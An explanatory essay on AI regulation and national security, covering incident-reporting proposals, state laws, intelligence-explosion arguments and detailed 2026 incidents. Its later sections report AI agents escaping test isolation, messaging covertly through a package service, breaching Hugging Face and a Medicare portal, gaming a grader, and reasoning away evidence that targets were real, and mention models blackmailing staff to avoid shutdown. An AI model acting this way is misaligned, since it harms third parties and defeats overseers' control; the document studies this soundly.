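Before releasing a frontier model, a developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the model does not pose, for example, an unacceptable cyber threat. Any later event that weakened a claim in this document would count as an incident, whether or not it harmed anyone. Suppose a developer has claimed that its model cannot help a non-expert attack critical infrastructure, and then finds that the model is coaching a user on how to attack an electricity substation. The developer would have to tell a government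 agency within 24 hours. The agency would coordinate efforts to contain the threat and could investigate the cause. It could then require all relevant developers to improve their safeguards.

Ortega finds precedents for each step:

- In 2024 an American nuclear operator reported that a secondary containment system had not worked for eight hours, although nothing suggested that the reactor would melt down.
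- Laboratories must tell the National Institutes of Health within 24 hours if an organism covered by its genetic engineering rules escapes containment.
- After a fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in 1975, regulators started a research programme that led to new fire rules in 1980.
- After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, they stationed at least two inspectors at every plant.

Ortega's reason for grouping these industries with AI is less convincing than the precedents. He calls them "security-critical" because their worst cases could kill thousands of people quickly, but industries with similar death tolls may need quite different rules. Aviation meets this definition only because of the attacks of September 11, 2001, since the worst accident he cites, the 1977 collision at Tenerife, killed 583 people.

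A better reason to copy incident reporting is that near misses are more common than disasters and often have the same causes. This probably holds for AI too, since an agent that evades its controls during a harmless task might also do so during a dangerous one. Ortega acknowledges that developers could avoid reports by making as few claims as possible, and suggests that the agency might review each national security case before release. He leaves open how the scheme would apply to open-weight models, whose developers may never hear about an incident.

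In *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, Egan, Michaels and Withers also recommend a standing procedure for learning from AI incidents. They argue that it would help the industry too, by making a public backlash like the one against nuclear power less likely.

### How far the law has followed

So far, American AI law has copied aviation's reporting rules much more than its certification requirements. Three states have passed laws regulating large developers of frontier AI. The details below come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) and, for the White House accord, IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

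| Measure | Date | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers, report critical safety incidents within 15 days |
| New York, RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Takes effect in January 2027 | Similar to the other two, with annual independent audits from 2028 |
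| White House accord | Signed in September 2026 | Voluntary: internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor, a board committee |

None of these makes a developer wait for government approval. Amodei, whose company supported all three state laws, calls them transparency legislation. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compared state bills up to June 2026 and found that modest ones, which mirrored what companies already did, became law, while the most demanding failed.

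The laws also depend on definitions that may need to change. SB 53 sets its threshold for covering a model at 10²⁶ computing operations. When Anthropic endorsed the bill, it warned that some powerful models might fall below this threshold, and Anthropic's own framework now uses one ten times lower.

*The Frontier Act* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026), a federal bill from July, would also define an incident differently from Anthropic's framework. The bill would count any loss of control of a frontier model as a critical safety incident, while the framework counts loss of control only if it causes death or injury. The bill is closer to aviation on this point because it treats near misses as worth reporting.

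The White House accord, which President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed on September 29, goes further than California or New York on outside auditing, but it is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Its text leaves open whether the steps will later become law. In December, the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the month (CNA, 2026, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month after that, so some auditors may start work before there is a standard to check against.

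The AI companies are also hiring their own auditors. Aviation has had trouble with even less independent checks. The FAA let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, whose flight-control software could push the nose down because of one faulty sensor. Two of the planes crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. An outside auditor is more independent than an employee, but still has a reason to please a client. Assigning auditors at random, as Anthropic suggests, would remove some of that pressure.

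### Countless uses, and users who mean harm

An airliner has one main use, and its manufacturer can state the speeds, altitudes and loads at which it is safe. People use a single AI model for tasks as different as homework and hacking, so nobody can test every use in advance.

Amodei's proposal partly avoids this problem by testing for a few dangers and leaving other harms, such as bad medical advice, to other rules. This should work fairly well for an ability that testers can define, such as finding flaws in software, but less well for loss of control, which could happen during almost any task. Customers may also change what a model does after release by connecting it to new tools. They can do this without asking anyone, whereas an airline needs a new approval to make a major change to an aircraft.

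Malicious users are a harder problem for the comparison. The target of one failure in a billion hours is for accidents, but an attacker can search for the one request in a billion that gets past a model's safeguards, then reuse it and share it. A low failure rate in random tests therefore gives little protection against misuse. Even a well-tested model can also fail to detect misuse when the request looks harmless, as in Narayanan and Kapoor's example of the persuasive email.

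Supporters can reply that aviation also deals with malice, through other means such as passenger screening. These measures can fail too. After 2001, airlines fitted reinforced cockpit doors to keep hijackers out. In 2015, a Germanwings co-pilot used one to lock out the captain and flew the plane into a mountain, killing all 150 people on board.

For AI, the equivalent of a safety test would be to pay skilled people to attack the system and measure how much time, money and expertise they need. Amodei's proposal already requires regular tests of this kind to protect model weights from theft. Regulators could also set a minimum level of difficulty for bypassing a model's safeguards, though they would have to keep raising it as attackers got better tools. This minimum would not help with a downloaded model, because its users can remove the safeguards.

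### When the comparison would stop working

Amodei writes that the most powerful AI systems may come to resemble "weaponizable nuclear materials" rather than aircraft, perhaps relatively soon, and so threaten humanity as well as public safety. Governments might then need more aggressive measures. His example is severe biological risk, where attackers have a strong advantage over defenders. But he would not impose these measures yet, for the same reason he was wary of detailed rules in 2024.

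It makes sense to let the comparison change with what AI can do, and this avoids a fruitless argument about whether AI is "really" a product or a weapon. But the essay gives no measurable sign of when the comparison should change. Amodei's choice of comparison also depends on the subject. In the essay's section on geopolitics, he already compares AI with nuclear weapons and calls for tighter export controls on chips.

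Within three months, Amodei was asking for more than product testing. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argued that companies must slow the improvement of their models so that safety work can keep up. His reasons were that AI was increasingly helping to build its successors and that a swarm of OpenAI agents had launched cyberattacks on targets unrelated to its task. He wanted outside evaluators to work inside AI companies with nearly the same access as employees, and cited bank supervisors as a precedent.

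In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) added speed limits on recursive self-improvement to his proposals for legislation. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It's* (2026) describes a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a powerful new model to develop a more advanced one. The FAA has never needed a rule like this because aircraft, like atomic bombs, cannot help anyone design their successors.

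Some critics think even this is too weak. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, has proposed a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Amodei asserts, but doesn't really argue, that good engineering and moderate caution can make the risks acceptable. Mowshowitz agrees that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, apart from their economic and social effects. Aviation became safe partly because engineers could study each crash and correct the next design. AI developers would have no such chance if humanity could not recover from the first serious loss of control over a much more capable system.

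## The view that advanced AI has no precedent

Aviation-style regulation assumes that people can correct their mistakes, and nuclear deterrence assumes that people decide when to use the weapons. Those who think advanced AI has no precedent expect these assumptions to fail once AI is more capable than its makers. They are mostly talking about AGI and superintelligence, so their case depends more on reasoning than on evidence about present models.

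### The last invention

The best-known version of their argument comes from a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing on breaking German codes. I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, reasoned roughly as follows:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
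3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design still better ones.
4. An "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

Good concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". An article in Gizmodo quoted the sentence without this proviso, the only part that raises the problem of safety.

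If Good was right, an ultraintelligent machine would differ in kind from every earlier invention. Steam engines made coal and iron cheaper, which helped people build more steam engines, but people still had to think of the improvements.

The explosion depends on how the gains change from one generation of machines to the next. Suppose the first machine improves on its makers by one unit, and each later machine adds half as much as the one before. The total gain is 1 + ½ + ¼ and so on, which never exceeds 2. More generally, if each gain is r times the last and r is less than 1, the total cannot exceed 1/(1 − r). If r is 1 or more, there is no limit. Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine does not determine r, although he called the explosion unquestionable. Better designs might become harder to find, or testing them might take chips and experiments that intelligence alone cannot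 supply.

Good also thought that human survival depended on building such a machine early, but he later drew the opposite conclusion about policy from the same argument. According to James Barrat's book *Our Final Invention*, by 1998 he suspected that "extinction" was a better word than "survival", because international competition would stop people from controlling the machines.

### Why a machine might resist its makers

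The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, in *Implications of Artificial General Intelligence on National and International Security*, argues that the machine might not be docile, because an agent can achieve almost any long-term goal more reliably if nobody switches it off. It might therefore protect itself even if its makers gave it a harmless goal and never mentioned survival. By comparison, an aircraft with a design flaw does not try to stop engineers from fixing it. Bengio writes that a superintelligent system could protect itself by copying itself to computers around the world and persuading or threatening people. Once robots had made it independent of humans, it might kill everyone, perhaps with an engineered virus.

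Bengio also expects the change to be fast. Training a model takes tens of thousands of chips, but copies of the trained model could then do the work of hundreds of thousands of researchers. He reports that some experts expect the step from AGI to superintelligence to take between a few months and a few years. The copies would help less if they all had to wait for the same experiments.

The argument that self-preservation would be useful to an agent that consistently pursues a goal does not show that training produces such agents. Dario Amodei makes this objection in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He thinks theorists wrongly picture AI as relentlessly pursuing one narrow goal, whereas Anthropic's researchers find that models pick up a wide range of humanlike personalities from human writing.

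Amodei doesn't find this very reassuring. Developers have seen models deceive people, cheat and, in staged tests, blackmail fictional employees who were about to shut them down. A paranoid or violent personality could be as dangerous as calculated power-seeking. He denies that catastrophe is inevitable, or even probable from first principles, but thinks a highly capable agent is a serious danger if its makers can't reliably control it.

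The essay centers on a thought experiment in which 50 million people, each more capable than any Nobel laureate, appear somewhere in the world in about 2027 and think at ten or more times human speed. A national security adviser would want to know whether this new country was hostile, whether terrorists could hire its citizens, and whether a dictator already owned it. Amodei expects the adviser to call it "the single most serious national security threat" in a century, and possibly ever. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) pointed out in *‘Country of geniuses in a data center’* that Amodei did not say which threat of a century ago he had in mind.

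A country is an odd comparison for something supposedly without precedent, since governments have thousands of years of experience with countries. The comparison is most useful for showing how AI differs from a country. Countries can keep one another in check because they have different interests, but AI systems might not, because companies train them in similar ways and the same fault could appear in many of them at once. Amodei was also describing AI that he thought might be only one or two years away. When he compared AI with aircraft five months later, he limited the comparison to AI at its current stage.

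### RAND's five problems

In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Jim Mitre (2025) divides the danger into parts that are easier to compare with the past. Mitre, who directs RAND's work on global and emerging risks, gave this testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, drawing on a paper he wrote with Joel Predd. He asked the senators to imagine a company announcing a model that could do the work of a million programmers as good as the top 1 per cent.

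AGI might suddenly produce a decisive weapon, such as a cyberattack so thorough that the victim could not strike back in kind. The atomic bomb posed the same problem in 1945, but it was a single weapon, and an AI system that could do research might find several.

AGI might also change what makes a country powerful, for instance by making it easier to find hidden forces or by favouring large numbers of weapons over precise ones. Railways, radio and aircraft had similar effects. Mitre adds that adopting a technology has tended to matter more than inventing it. Britain pioneered the aircraft carrier, for example, but by 1941 Japan and the United States had stronger carrier fleets. AGI would make such shifts in power larger or faster, but they would not be a new kind of problem.

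Advanced AI might give non-experts a "malicious mentor" that takes them through each step of making a weapon. Instructions for explosives have been available in books and on websites for decades, but a book can't answer questions or work out why an attempt failed. Mitre acknowledges that knowing how to build a weapon is different from building one, though he thinks AI agents may help with some of the work.

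An AGI that acts independently, escapes onto the internet and resists being turned off is the hardest problem to match with an earlier technology. In 1988 a student's experimental worm spread out of control to thousands of computers, much faster than its author had intended, but it could not make plans or respond to the people removing it. Since Mitre testified, some AI agents have attacked targets unrelated to their tasks, which makes the problem less hypothetical.

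Finally, the race to build AGI might itself cause a war. Mitre compares this to the nuclear arms race, and warns that leaders' beliefs about a rival's progress could matter as much as the rival's actual progress. In the late 1950s American politicians warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. The United States expanded its missile programme partly in response, although satellites later showed that the Soviets had only a handful of long-range missiles.

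Earlier technologies therefore posed at least four of the five problems in some form. AGI might pose all five at once, and solutions to one can make another worse, as Mitre stressed in a talk summarised in NSI's *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025). For instance, a government that rushes to get the decisive weapon first adds to the instability and leaves itself less time to make its systems controllable.

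Bengio says much the same about his own list of threats, which also includes the loss of democracy. He argues that democracy has worked because no one person could easily defeat a majority able to communicate and organise, but that whoever controlled the first superintelligence might be able to do so.

### Five properties that might be new

These arguments depend on five properties that advanced AI would have. For each property, the table gives an earlier case and what would follow from that property alone.

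| Property | Earlier case | What it shows on its own |
|---|---|---|
| It pursues goals | A homing torpedo steers itself towards a ship | New in kind only if the system makes its own plans in unfamiliar situations |
| It substitutes for expertise in general | Calculators and tax software each replaced one kind of expertise | A difference of degree, until there is no field left in which people do better |
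| It helps to improve itself | Lathes made more accurate parts for better lathes | A difference of degree while people direct the research, but new in kind if nobody needs to |
| People can copy it like a file | Any computer program | Nothing new |
| Developers train it and do not design its behaviour in detail | Farmers bred animals without knowing any genetics | Unusual for a machine, and a reason to distrust predictions about it |

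The first and third rows contain the strongest claims, and both are about systems more independent than most of today's. Only the last row is very relevant to the claim that the past gives no usable frequencies, because developers can't work out a model's behaviour from its parts the way engineers can for an aircraft. A model may also act differently once it is more capable or has more opportunities to do harm.

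### Companies, armies, rabbits and markets

Some historical and biological cases resemble advanced AI more closely than any machine does. James Miller's *Precedents for the Unprecedented* lists thirteen ways superintelligence could cause a catastrophe and gives historical or biological precedents for each. The dangers include a stronger party taking over, competition that punishes caution, and institutions that drift away from their founders' aims.

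One of Miller's best cases is the Janissaries, soldiers whom the Ottoman sultans tried to train for loyalty. The sultans took boys from Christian families in the Balkans, converted them to Islam, raised them in barracks and made them slaves of the court so that they would have no other allegiance. This worked for generations, but the Janissaries gradually acquired wealth and interests of their own. They killed the reforming sultan Osman II and obstructed military reform until Mahmud II destroyed the corps in 1826.

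Other cases match particular properties of AI. The East India Company began as a trading firm and came to tax and rule much of India with its own army. Rabbits in Australia and brown tree snakes on Guam spread from small introductions because they reproduced quickly. Breeders who selected silver foxes only for tameness also changed the animals' skulls, ears and coats. Miller thinks developers who train a model to be helpful may likewise get flattery and concealment they did not intend.

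Miller uses these precedents to make the danger credible, and a familiar risk can still be grave. But Miller, who wrote the essay with extensive help from AI, collected cases that ended badly for the weaker party or the employer. Foreign soldiers have also stayed loyal to their employers. Hundreds of Swiss Guards died defending the French king's palace in 1792, and Gurkhas have fought for Britain for two centuries. Weaker powers have also won, as Ethiopia did against better-equipped Italy in 1896. Nobody can tell how often such situations end badly without counting these cases too. *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* similarly argues that most stories used to predict the future are too specific to be probable.

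Some of the cases also fail Hesse's test that a precedent must share the cause of the outcome. Miller uses Hernán Cortés's defeat of the Aztecs to show what a small group can do with slightly better information and coordination. Cortés did exploit divisions among his enemies, but smallpox, which had nothing to do with good planning, also devastated the Aztec capital during the war.

Companies and states may be closer precedents than conquerors. In *The Handover*, the political theorist David Runciman treats them as artificial agents that people created centuries ago and still struggle to control. A company can outlive its founders and pursue aims that none of its employees would choose. *Maybe We Already Have Runaway Machines*, a New Yorker review of the book, nevertheless says that a superintelligence that behaved like a murderous sociopath, or worked for one, would be "both genuinely bad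 and genuinely new".

One reason is that companies and armies consist of people, some of whom leak, resign or refuse. In 1802 Napoleon sent several thousand Polish soldiers to Haiti to crush what they thought was a mutiny. When they learned they were fighting former slaves who wanted to stay free, some deserted or changed sides. Amodei worries that AI would remove this limit on tyrants, who have always needed people to carry out their orders.

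In ChinaTalk's July 2025 interview *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*, Danzig, a former secretary of the US Navy, compares AI to the coming of the market in Europe between 1500 and 1700. People left family workshops for the cities, and nation-states arose. Danzig thinks nobody in 1500 could have foreseen these changes, and that the effects of AI are just as hard to predict. He expects AI's effects to arrive in perhaps less than a decade.

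Danzig's comparison therefore offers an earlier case in which people had no useful precedent. It also shows how people could lose control gradually, through many separate decisions, since nobody designed the market or could switch it off. It is little help in understanding a single system that deceives its makers. The short timescale is the least supported part, because the market and electricity both took much longer to change how people lived.

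Danzig is sceptical of the concept of AGI. He thinks AI will advance quickly at some tasks, such as attacking and defending software, and slowly at others. He complains that officials use the prospect of AGI as an excuse to put off adopting the AI they already have. Expecting something unprecedented can evidently make a government less prepared. He recalls that after nuclear weapons arrived, some people wrongly thought strong conventional forces were no longer necessary.

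### Whether the combination is new

People who hold the fourth view can accept all these precedents and reply that nothing in the past had all five properties. For example, rabbits multiply but can't do research, and a company that hires experts can't make a thousand copies of its best one overnight.

Human beings come closest to being a precedent for advanced AI. They pursue goals, master new fields, teach their successors and learn in ways that nobody designed in detail, but unlike software, they can't be copied. They are also the only known case of a much more intelligent kind of agent arriving among others, and Miller treats what happened to other animals as a warning. However, chimpanzees did not design humans, test them or decide how many to make, as people do with AI systems.

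Each property would also make the others more dangerous. Training one virologist takes many years, but a developer that has trained one expert model can run millions of copies. If the model tried to avoid being shut down, switching off one computer would not stop the copies running on others. And because developers train models without designing their goals in detail, they might not know what the copies were trying to do.

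This is probably the best version of the view, because finding a precedent for each property does not refute it. It also offers some hope, since removing one property could make the rest much safer. A system that only answered questions, without pursuing its own goals, would have little reason to preserve itself. A company that kept its model weights secure would limit who could copy them. But each of these choices has drawbacks, and Bengio stresses the commercial and military value of AI that can plan and act by itself.

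### What precaution would require

Bengio thinks the lack of precedent calls for caution even if catastrophe is unlikely. The harm could be irreversible, and governments may need years to negotiate treaties, while companies release new models much faster. He wants heavy investment in AI with safety guarantees that would still hold for superintelligence, much more government control over frontier laboratories, and technology to check whether countries follow a treaty. He also suggests a network of non-profit laboratories in different countries under international control.

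The cautious choice is not always obvious. In 1965 Good thought the cautious choice was to build the machine early. Someone who mainly fears dictatorship may see government control of the laboratories as the greater danger, and delaying AI could delay treatments for people who are already ill. If every option carries some unprecedented risk, a rule against taking such risks would forbid every option.

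Bengio partly anticipates this problem by asking for solutions to each threat that do not worsen the others. Research on verifying treaties seems to meet this standard, but racing a rival to build AGI does not. Mitre recommends that the US government plan in advance for a loss of control or a surprise Chinese lead. Such plans would cost little, and even people who doubt that AGI is near could support them.

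### Estimating a risk that has never occurred

Narayanan and Kapoor agree that there is no good precedent for human extinction caused by AI, but in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they conclude from this that governments should not rely on estimates of its probability. Insurers can price a policy because they have records of many similar cases, and astronomers can estimate the risk from asteroids using physics. They argue that neither method works for extinction caused by AI, which leaves only the personal judgement of forecasters. They also contrast AI with insurance in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute.

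Those judgements differ widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent, while the median forecaster with an excellent record on other questions put it at 0.38 per cent. Bengio cites a survey of nearly 3,000 machine-learning researchers in which 37.8 to 51.4 per cent, depending on the question's wording, gave at least a 10 per cent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

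A forecaster's record on ordinary questions is also weak evidence of their skill with very rare events. Suppose one forecaster gives each new technology of some type a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, and another gives it a 0.01 per cent chance. If n such technologies turn out to be safe, the evidence favours the second forecaster by a factor of (0.9999/0.99)ⁿ. This factor reaches 20 only after about 300 safe cases. There are not 300 superintelligences to observe, and one disaster might leave nobody to learn from it.

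Defenders of forecasting can reply that governments have to make a decision anyway, and that if they do nothing, they are treating the risk as small. Governments also do not always need an exact estimate of the risk. Suppose a safety measure costs $10 billion and might prevent a disaster that would cost $100 trillion. The measure is worth the money if it lowers the probability of the disaster by more than 0.01 percentage points, whether the initial risk was 1 per cent or 20 per cent.

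This reasoning is useful for a severe pandemic, if experts can estimate how much the measure would help. It works badly for extinction, because many people consider the loss so great that even a tiny, speculative reduction in risk would justify almost any sacrifice. Policymakers then can't use the calculation to tell a sensible policy from a foolish one. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that putting numbers on such a guess can make it look like evidence.

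But the same uncertainty weakens some of their own conclusions. They had written that policies restricting AI development were unnecessary and likely to increase the risk of extinction. A reader commenting on their newsletter, AI Snake Oil, accepted that the forecasts were unreliable but asked how they could then be so confident in this claim. They have arguments for it, such as the danger of concentrating control over AI in a few hands, but Bengio has arguments too. Without past cases, nobody can measure how often superintelligence causes extinction, so governments can only compare the arguments and look for evidence on narrower questions that researchers can test, such as how often AI agents disobey instructions and how much a model helps a novice with dangerous work.

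## Whether AI acts on its own in ways no earlier technology did

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' computers without anyone telling them to. A year earlier, when such behaviour was still largely hypothetical, RAND had listed AI as an independent actor among its five hard problems. But for decades programs have done things their makers did not want, so the break-ins are new only if they differ from the older cases in an important way.

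### Three older programs that went wrong

In 1988, Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, wrote a worm that got out of control. He expected administrators to block it by making their machines look already infected, so he had it install another copy one time in seven even when a machine appeared to have one. That rate was so high that computers filled up with copies and stopped working. By a common estimate, the worm reached 6,000 machines, about a tenth of the internet.

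The Stuxnet worm, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, sabotaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant. It also spread to about 100,000 computers, many of them outside Iran, which led security researchers to discover it in 2010. It was designed to do damage only where it detected particular industrial equipment, so it did little harm to most of those computers.

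The flash crash of May 2010 involved several programs at once. An investment firm set one of them to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-speed trading programs bought some of the contracts and traded them rapidly with one another. This raised the volume, so the first program sold faster. Share prices plunged within minutes, then began to recover after an automatic five-second pause in futures trading.

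In all three cases, people had written the rules and misjudged what would happen when a program followed them. AI agents, by contrast, are said to choose methods that nobody specified. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) mentions a rough precedent even for this. About a decade ago, a program that OpenAI had trained to play a boat-racing game learned to hit the same targets repeatedly for points instead of finishing the race. But that program could only steer a boat in a game, whereas an AI agent can try almost anything that software can do.

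### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit flaws in software. Each agent had to break into a program and retrieve a hidden piece of text, called a flag. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. It had also cut the agents off from the internet and one another. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some of those may have been impossible.

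The agents found they could leave messages for one another in a service that supplied them with software packages. They also reached the internet by exploiting flaws in the same service. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Later they gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

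Three outside researchers, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments. Others risked ruining their own attempts at the test because the results would help the group. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published account, but the researchers say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted.

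Much of the evidence about the agents' reasons comes from their chains of thought, the working notes a model writes before it acts. Many agents had already worked out how to produce the flag by cheating, but they had read a published description of the test and concluded that the scorer would check how they got the flag. Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool this check. OpenAI's version of the scorer had no such check, so the attack could not have raised the agents' scores.

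Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16, before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. An alarm at OpenAI went off on July 19. Staff made the connection the next day, and the company announced it on July 21.

OpenAI had missed several earlier warnings. In late May, one of its teams saw agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission. An alert on June 27 led staff to the same test, but they decided not to stop it. A week later the agents' activity crashed the package service. OpenAI repaired it and resumed testing on July 7. By the next day the agents had found another way to communicate.

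The Record reported that OpenAI called the incident "unprecedented". OpenAI's technical report more precisely describes it as the first known case of a group of automated agents carrying out an attack without authorisation. That description seems right. The Morris worm also attacked thousands of computers automatically, but its author chose its methods and decided to release it.

### Three incidents at Anthropic

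OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases, all in hacking exercises run with an outside firm, Irregular. The instructions told Claude it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Unlike OpenAI's agents, Claude did not have to break out to reach the internet.

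| Model | What it did | Damage | When it saw signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with the same name as the exercise's fictional target | Obtained credentials and access to several hundred rows of company data | Recognised that the company was real and carried on |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Put a malicious package on the public registry for Python software | 15 real systems ran the package, and the model used one security company's stolen credentials to get further in | Considered that the internet might be real, then argued that it was simulated |
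| An internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets for a way in | Broke into one company's application | Eventually concluded that the target was real and stopped |

The earliest of these attacks happened in April. Anthropic began its search on July 23, found all three cases the next day, contacted the affected organisations on July 27 and published its account on July 30. The two organisations it managed to reach had not noticed the attacks.

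Anthropic at first blamed the incidents mainly on the faulty set-up, because Claude had kept writing that the internet was simulated. It retracted this explanation in September, after showing other copies of Mythos 5 individual pieces of evidence from that model's incident without the surrounding context. Those copies were much more likely to recognise that the evidence came from a real system. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue, which the company calls biased reasoning, and that the models had also been reckless. By then it had found a fourth case, from January, that its first search had missed. A much wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

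### The Medicare portal

Unlike these agents, the one that got into an Australian government website on June 18 was not supposed to be hacking anything. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI had asked it to find information online about public spending on medicines, as part of an internal test. The website, a portal for statistics from Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, denied it some of the information. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* reports that the agent got past the restrictions, viewed non-public statistics and file names, and wrote files to an internal server. The government said that the agent had not accessed anyone's medical records. OpenAI said publicly that its models had taken "actions we did not intend".

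OpenAI discovered the breach on August 11, while searching for misbehaviour by its models, but did not tell the government until September 10, 84 days after the breach. It sent the notice to a public mailbox that researchers use to report security flaws. OpenAI said it had spent the intervening month validating and investigating the facts. It has also said that neither it nor the wider AI community has a clear standard for reporting such behaviour (Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*). Ortega's proposed legal duty to report AI incidents would have set a limit of 24 hours.

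The Medicare case caused the least damage of these incidents, but it may be the most worrying because the agent was looking up statistics, the kind of work people give agents every day. When an agent attacks the wrong target during a hacking exercise, the exercise at least partly explains the attack. The public still doesn't know exactly how the agent in the Medicare case got in or what its chain of thought contained.

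### Whether training teaches models to please their grader

OpenAI's agents put great effort into satisfying a check that did not exist. Their training may explain why. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, an automated grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers hope the model will learn to do what they want, but it might instead learn to do whatever the grader rewards. Its behaviour would be the same in either case as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

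To tell them apart, researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI changed what models believed about their grader (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*). They worked roughly as follows:

1. They took saved versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one training run, which had not included safety training.
2. They generated thousands of fake articles, memos and other documents, in which the grader preferred one thing and users or OpenAI's leaders preferred the opposite.
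3. They trained one copy of each version on these documents, and another copy on documents with the preferences swapped.
4. They gave both copies the same tasks and measured the difference in their behaviour.

The researchers avoided simply telling the models what the grader wanted, because a capable model might have recognised this as a test. They set the grader's preference against another party's because, in early trials, models that learned one party's preference often assumed that everyone else shared it. They also checked the method on models they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leaders. On short programming tasks, it correctly identified whom each model had learned to please.

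Most of the experiments used harmless choices of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions of o3 followed the grader's preference more often than earlier versions did. When the documents described a conflict between the preferences of users and OpenAI's leaders instead, the results changed little during training.

In another experiment, with more serious implications, the model had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

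| Version of o3 | When the grader supposedly rewarded finishing | When the grader supposedly rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Believing that the grader rewarded finishing roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise in the earlier version and multiplied them by nearly 70 in the late one. Højmark and colleagues also tested gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model. After training that taught it to cheat on tests, its average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points.

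These results apply only to programming tasks and to versions of o3 without safety training. They do not show how often o3 lies to its users. In the earlier version, both sets of documents made broken promises rarer, probably because both mentioned honesty so much. The method also cannot distinguish a model that seeks approval for its own sake from one that seeks it to protect some other goal.

Even so, the study makes it more plausible that reinforcement learning contributed to the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI's own investigation also supports this. It found that cheating and probing for weaknesses became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model involved, and that in some cases the grader rewarded them.

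### Whether the agents went rogue

Some commentators deny that the incidents show AI rebelling. In *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue*, Archer (2026), writing with Nobel Suhendra, argues that the idea of rogue AI is self-contradictory because it requires a system intelligent enough to overpower humanity but unable to notice when following an order literally has become absurd. They argue that a truly general intelligence would stop and ask what the order was for. They call language models "plot extenders", which continue whatever story their instructions began and cannot question it. On this view, the Hugging Face breach shows the limits of AI's generality.

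Parts of the record fit this description well. When real computers showed the year as 2026, Mythos 5 took the date as proof that someone had staged the scenario. OpenAI's agents spent days trying to deceive a scorer that was not monitoring them.

Other parts of the incident don't fit Archer and Suhendra's view that the agents were just continuing a story. Some of OpenAI's agents called the attack unethical and refused to take part. Others noted that it was probably unauthorised and joined in anyway. One hesitated until another agent posted "GO" on the message board, which it took as permission. Archer and Suhendra could reply that a refusal also just continues a story, but then it is hard to see what behaviour could count against their view.

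They also assume that an intelligent agent would stop carrying out an order once it understood that the order was absurd. But people often do things they know their employer would object to, as embezzlers do.

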